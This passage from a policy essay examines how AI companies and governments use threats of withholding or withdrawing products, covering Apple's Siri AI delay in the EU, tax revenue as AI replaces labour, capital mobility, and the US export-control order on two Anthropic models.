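The largest case began on 8 June 2026, when Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that its new assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software, and gave no release date. According to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026), the relevant provision is Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires gatekeepers to let rivals work with the same device features as their own services. Apple said this would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and act inside other apps, although attackers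 can hijack such systems. It had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to control what rival assistants could do, and wanted to introduce it over 18 months.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products. He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Both his account and Apple's imply that Apple wanted to launch its own assistant before rivals had full access, and that the Commission would not allow the head start. Besides the engineering costs, complying would therefore have required Apple to share a feature that might persuade people to buy an iPhone.

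The tone later softened. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had a "constructive" call on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October Apple also called its work with the EU "constructive", but it kept a new home device, the HomeView, off the European market, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026). In early November Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (MobiFlip, 2026) guessed that it would arrive in spring 2027.

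### How to tell the motives apart

Companies withhold products for several reasons, and in press releases they usually give the most respectable one. Their conduct in other markets and the events that finally lead them to release the product are better evidence of their motives.

| Main motive | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Legal uncertainty | The firm releases the product once a regulator or court settles the question, and releases it sooner where regulators give clearer answers |
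| Compliance cost | The firm releases the product wherever the rule does not apply, and in the EU once it has adapted the product |
| Bargaining | The firm asks for a change in the law, publicises the delay, and releases the product after a concession without adapting it |
| Safety or a government order | An authority has issued an order, or the firm holds the product back everywhere the same danger exists |

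The ChatGPT suspension belongs in the last row because it followed an Italian order. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 belongs there too, because an American export-control order forced it. Meta's release in Britain suggests that legal uncertainty was its reason for withholding the product from the European Union.

Apple offered Siri AI to Europeans on Macs but not on iPhones and iPads, whose operating systems the Commission has designated under the DMA. The Mac's has not been designated. The users and the privacy law are the same, so the additional DMA duties are the most likely reason Apple treated the devices differently. The Mac release also counts against mobiFlip's suspicion that Apple blamed the EU because the assistant was unfinished, though Siri AI did not yet support German and several other languages.

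There are also signs that Apple was bargaining. It had already asked for the law's repeal, and it cited the delayed features in a paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register. It explained Siri AI's absence from Europe in part of its June keynote and in press briefings. China was also to go without the assistant for regulatory reasons, but Apple mentioned this in a one-sentence footnote, according to The Verge Today (2026). A company can have a real compliance problem and also use it to campaign against the law, as Apple seems to have done. Outsiders cannot easily test Apple's safety argument, because the danger it describes arises only where a law makes it admit rival assistants.

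Bargaining can also lead a firm to withhold a profitable feature. Suppose a feature would earn €150 million and cost €100 million to make compliant, for a profit of €50 million. If withholding it gives a 20% chance of a rule change worth €500 million, the expected gain is €100 million, which is more than the firm would make by releasing it. That gain depends on how likely officials are to give way, so the Commission has a reason to refuse exemptions even when one would get Europeans a product sooner. Regnier said it would grant none, just as the police would not excuse a driver from the speed limit.

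### The Brussels effect and Europe's dependence

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has argued that the EU can regulate companies far beyond its borders, which she calls the Brussels effect. In her account, a bank can move its trading to another financial centre, but a company that sells to consumers cannot move the EU's 450 million people to a country with looser rules. To sell to them, it has to meet EU standards, wherever it is based. It then often applies those standards worldwide, because making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for example, gave the iPhone a USB-C port everywhere in 2023, ahead of an EU rule on chargers.

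The first half of the argument holds up well for AI. OpenAI changed ChatGPT for Italy alone, and none of the companies in these disputes left the EU. The second half is weaker, because software is easier to vary by market than a charging socket. Apple can switch off an assistant on European iPhones and leave it on in America. Bradford recognised this limit. Her theory predicts worldwide standards only where companies can't cheaply divide their products by market.

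Farrell and Newman (2015), in *Structuring Power*, add that a firm's exit options result from political struggles, not simply from globalisation. Governments can reduce these options by extending the reach of their own laws or by changing the rules in other countries. The GDPR and the AI Act take the first approach. Both cover foreign companies that serve people in the EU, much as California's SB 1047 would have covered developers based in other states. A rule can also leave an exit open, as the DMA did for Apple. If the Commission had also designated the Mac, Apple would have had to comply or withhold Siri AI there too, at a higher cost.

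Europe's dependence on American technology makes the threat of withdrawal more serious. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers about 15%. Losing those services would do far more damage than the delayed release of an AI assistant, since hospitals, banks and ministries run on them. But with that market share, the providers would lose enormous revenue by leaving, so a company acting for profit has little reason to carry out such a threat. The US government might order a withdrawal for reasons unrelated to profit, so it has more usable leverage from Europe's dependence than the companies do.

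### Whether the threats won anything

The best candidate for a concession is the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into regulated products.

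Late technical standards explain the delay better than exit threats do. Companies were supposed to show that they met the high-risk duties by following detailed European standards, but the bodies writing those standards had missed their 2025 deadline. Without them, firms would have had to guess how to comply. The amendment's contents also fit this explanation. The separate duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, matter more to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Officials trying to keep American developers from leaving would have had more reason to ease those duties first.

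European companies also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their main argument was competitiveness, a worry that had grown since Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in 2024 that Europe was falling behind. This is closer to structural power as Lindblom described it, because officials can worry about losing investment without any company threatening to move.

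Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also used instrumental power. They spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO, which also describes how they enlisted the American government. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. A tariff threat is more credible than a company's threat to leave, because the exporters and consumers who would pay for the tariff do not decide whether to impose it. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each of these pressures contributed, but the exit threats explain little that the other pressures do not.

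Another proposal came closer to what Meta had wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers could rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data. But regulators had largely accepted this a year earlier, so the change would mostly have written their view into law.

The Commission continued to enforce the DMA that summer. On 16 July 2026, five weeks after Apple's announcement, it ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services (European Commission, 2026). Google has until 2027 to comply, according to Wolters Kluwer. Apple (2026) had filed legal objections to a draft of the order, which relied on Article 6(7), the same provision that stood in the way of Siri AI.

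In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, went further, promising that Europe would shape the AI race. Sceptical members of the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). That limits Europe's say over how companies build their models much more than its say over what they sell to Europeans. Siri AI will be the next test. If Apple launches it in the EU before rival assistants get equal access, Apple will have gained, by withholding it, the head start that the Commission refused in June.

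## Whether the threat grows as AI replaces labour

All these disputes took place in economies where people still did most of the work. Workers in such economies have leverage over governments, which partly offsets investors' leverage. They can strike, they pay most of the tax, and they vote partly on what happens to their jobs and wages. If AI did most of their work, a strike would cost employers little and taxes on wages would raise less. Governments would depend more on the owners of AI systems and data centres, so those owners' threats to leave might be more effective.

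*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the first half of this argument. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend the vote. AI could gradually remove these needs as employers and public agencies switch to whatever works better, without any plot by machines or companies. Unions would lose leverage once employers had an alternative to their members. Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would not fully solve the problem, because citizens would rely on the state for income when it no longer needed them.

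Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other outside sources and rely less on taxing their citizens. The "intelligence curse" argument is based on the same comparison. Governments and companies invest in people because educated, healthy people produce more, and that investment stops being profitable once AI generates the income. The effect could be stronger than with oil, since oilfields run dry and need at least some workers. This argument is also closer to the idea of exit threats, because on this view a country that taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind countries that did not.

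The record of the oil states is more mixed than the comparison implies. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea, with similar resource income per head, still had a rate of 109. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, nevertheless lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare spending in Gulf monarchies such as Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. So people can have some hold over a government that does not need their labour, although Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to weaken this hold as well.

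Oil deposits cannot be moved to another country. Governments in the Middle East took over foreign companies' oilfields in the 1970s, and Norway taxes oil profits at 78% without driving the drillers away, because the oil is under Norwegian waters. Comparing AI to oil helps explain why a government might neglect its citizens, but it does not show that companies would gain power over the government. That depends on whether AI capital can earn as much elsewhere.

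### What happens to tax revenue

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has a total income of 100 and needs 24 in tax. It taxes wages at 30% throughout.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 |
| Revenue from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax rate on capital needed to reach 24 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Share of revenue from capital | 25% | 75% |
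| Revenue lost if a tenth of capital income leaves | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The last row holds wages fixed. The loss triples partly because a tenth of 80 is twice a tenth of 40. If capital income of 4 left in both cases, the loss would rise only from 2.5% to 3.75% of revenue. Capital owners as a group therefore gain more leverage than a single company of a given size.

The government could try to raise the tax on wages instead, but there is a limit to what it can collect. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate this limit in a model where a higher tax leads people to work less. The most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

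(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of output when wages are 60% of income. It drops to about 18% when wages are 20%, which is less than the 24 that the government in the illustration needs. As the labour share approaches zero, so does the limit.

Growth would ease the problem. If automation doubled total income to 200 and wages still made up a fifth of it, the old tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income would raise 36, which is 50% more than before. Two thirds of that revenue would come from capital, so the government would have more to lose from an exit, but it could also absorb the loss more easily.

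Korinek and Lockwood recommend first shifting taxes from wages to consumption. A constant consumption tax falls on whatever people spend, whether they earned it from work or from owning things, and it doesn't discourage saving. They estimate that a rate of about 37.5% would raise all current American tax revenue. Their model has no foreign country for capital to move to, but a consumption tax should also weaken exit threats, because a company cannot avoid a tax on its British customers by moving a data centre out of Britain. A country would still lose part of its tax base if AI profits went to owners who live and spend abroad.

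In the model's second stage, AI systems might reinvest most of what they produce, leaving little human consumption to tax. Governments would then have to tax the AI capital itself. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4% a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow for later. A government that feared an exit would also have to consider whether the tax would drive the capital abroad.

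### Jobs, benefits and AI services

In Block's account, governments depend on private investment for both jobs and tax revenue. AI may weaken one of these kinds of dependence and strengthen the other. This is an inference from his theory, which he developed for an economy where most people lived on wages.

When a car plant closes, thousands of people lose their jobs at once and know whom to blame. A data centre's departure eliminates few jobs, because most of the jobs, as in Virginia, come during construction. Voters would feel the loss mainly through the public budget, where the effects are slower and harder to trace to one company. During the shift to automation, an exit threat could therefore frighten voters less, even though an exit could cost the treasury more.

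That relief might not last if most people came to live on payments funded by taxes on AI capital, because an exit would then cut their income. Officials would face something like the old fear of unemployment, except that the loss could affect nearly everyone who received the payments.

Governments may also come to depend on the services that AI companies sell. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects restrictions on AI to require greater sacrifices as the economy, the military and ordinary people rely on it more. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse, more so than the political influence of AI companies. He is concerned with whether governments could still halt dangerous AI development, and he expects companies to resist mainly by lobbying. But the same dependence would strengthen a threat to withdraw a service. A country could wait a year for a new phone assistant more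 easily than a tax office that runs on one company's model could go a week without it.

### How easily AI capital could move

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think full automation would make capital more mobile. They accept that most equipment stays where its owners install it, but owners can move capital by putting their next investment elsewhere, and faster growth speeds this up. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and within a year if it is 100%. The shift would be faster still if equipment wore out or became obsolete sooner.

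Second, a factory today needs people who can run it, which ties much investment to places with a skilled workforce. Robots would remove that tie. Third, companies might eventually operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

The second reason matters most for exit threats, but it does not yet apply to data centres. They already need few local workers, but they need a great deal of electricity, which limits where they can go. Trammell and Patel themselves note that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf for its oil, not its labour. Countries with spare power can therefore bargain, but revenue from that power won't replace the income tax, since natural resources of all kinds earn only about 5% of world income.

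Mobility also limits Przeworski and Wallerstein's reassuring result about steady taxes. Korinek and Lockwood likewise argue that a government can tax rents, meaning profits above what an investor needs to go ahead, without discouraging investment. That holds if the investor is deciding whether to build, but it may not hold if the investor is deciding which country to build in.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and brings in 150 a year later, while an ordinary investment of 100 brings in 110. The data centre earns 40 more than the ordinary investment. If the company can deduct the full cost and pays a 50% tax, it keeps 20 of that extra profit, so the data centre is still worth building. If it could earn the same pre-tax profit in a country with a 20% tax, it would keep 32. A company that needs only one data centre would therefore build it in the second country.

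The example holds only if the company can earn the same profit in either country. If the extra 40 comes from selling to people in the first country, or from cheap hydroelectric power there, the company has to stay to earn it. A government can tax profits tied to customers, land and energy in its own country much more easily than profits from a model that the company can run anywhere.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) found that Trammell and Patel's essay mixed several questions that need separate answers, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The answer to one can change without the others changing. For example, chips already age quickly, although people still do most jobs. AI companies could therefore become more mobile well before governments lose their tax revenue from wages, while governments can still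 fall back on that and other income.

### Taxing, seizing, replacing or owning AI capital

The most direct way for a government to resist is to tax or seize a sunk investment, such as a finished data centre. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an unexpected one-off tax on existing capital does no economic damage, because the investment has already happened. But investors will expect the government to do it again. A state that seized a data centre would also have to replace the chips within a few years, and it might not have a model to run on them. Seizure works best as a threat against a company that is about to leave for good.

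A government could instead let the company leave and turn to its competitors, who would want its customers. Public bodies could also run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. Both options greatly weaken a threat by a single company, especially over a rule that its rivals would accept. They help less against a capital strike by many investors at once. Open-weight models also don't replace lost tax revenue, and somebody still has to pay for the computers.

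States could also agree not to undercut one another. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive global tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They think democratic support for such taxes might grow, since people would no longer need high pay as a reason to work hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But each country would gain by staying out of the agreement and attracting the capital that others taxed. Under full automation, such a country could grow large enough to ignore sanctions, which today's small tax havens cannot do.

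Recent experience supports their caution. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. In January 2026, under American pressure, they agreed to exempt groups with headquarters in the United States from its main provisions. This exemption covers most leading AI companies.

Public ownership avoids part of the problem. A state can hold shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund and receive dividends wherever they build. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil income, is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Korinek and Lockwood like such funds because their income would rise if AI succeeded, just as tax revenue from wages shrank. A government that buys shares early can lose a data centre without losing its whole stake in the company. But it would also have an interest in high profits, and so might regulate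 the company more gently.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Security gives governments another source of power. Block thought business loses much of its veto in a major war, and a security emergency involving AI could have a similar effect. The closest case so far began on 12 June 2026, when the American government restricted two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that export controls would apply to both models anywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons.

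The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor and said other companies' models could do the same things, but it complied.

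The government later let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove also pointed to Anthropic's federal contracts and its plans to go public, which open conflict with the government could have put at risk.

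Threatening to leave would have been of little use to Anthropic, because its headquarters and much of its business were in the United States and the controls restricted moving the two models abroad. The government also risked little, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products remained available. The confrontation was much smaller than a general fall in AI investment, so it is only a weak test of Block's wartime exception. The quick settlement doesn't show which side gave way, since Anthropic got its models back and the government got early access to the next ones.

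The government's legal position was also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law because it treated merely using a model as something the government could license. But the order took effect before any court could settle whether it was legal. By August the administration had reportedly completed a voluntary framework for new models, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called voluntary in name only.

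Foreign governments were in a much weaker position. Their citizens and companies lost both models overnight because of a decision in Washington, and owning the data centres that ran the models would not have given these governments the right to use them. As with Europe's reliance on American cloud services, the American government held the power, not the company. Using that power may also reduce it, because countries that respond by buying from several suppliers or running open-weight models will be harder for both Washington and companies to pressure. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order undercut the government's own programme to sell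 American AI abroad.

### How much labour AI has replaced so far

All of this assumes a large fall in the labour share, which may not happen. Trammell and Patel compare machines to hammers, since a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As long as production still needs people for some tasks, more machines make those people more valuable, and the labour share could even rise. It would collapse only if machines could do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, which it describes as assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. A slump caused by falling wages could interrupt that progress, since AI companies need customers with money.

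The American labour share has been falling, but AI did not start the decline. Kulveit and colleagues say the share was around 60% of GDP for more than a century. A narrower official measure, covering businesses outside farming, fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the drop since 2000 came before the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT.

AI appears to have begun affecting employment for some groups of workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2025 they reported that employment in this group had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the fall, although the researchers tried to account for shocks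 to individual firms. Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear disruption to the American labour market as a whole in October 2025. Both studies predate the models released in 2026, so they may understate the current effect.

Government revenue has changed even less. Corporate taxes supplied only about 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Most rich countries still rely mainly on taxing wages and spending, so they remain much closer to the first column of the revenue example than to the second.
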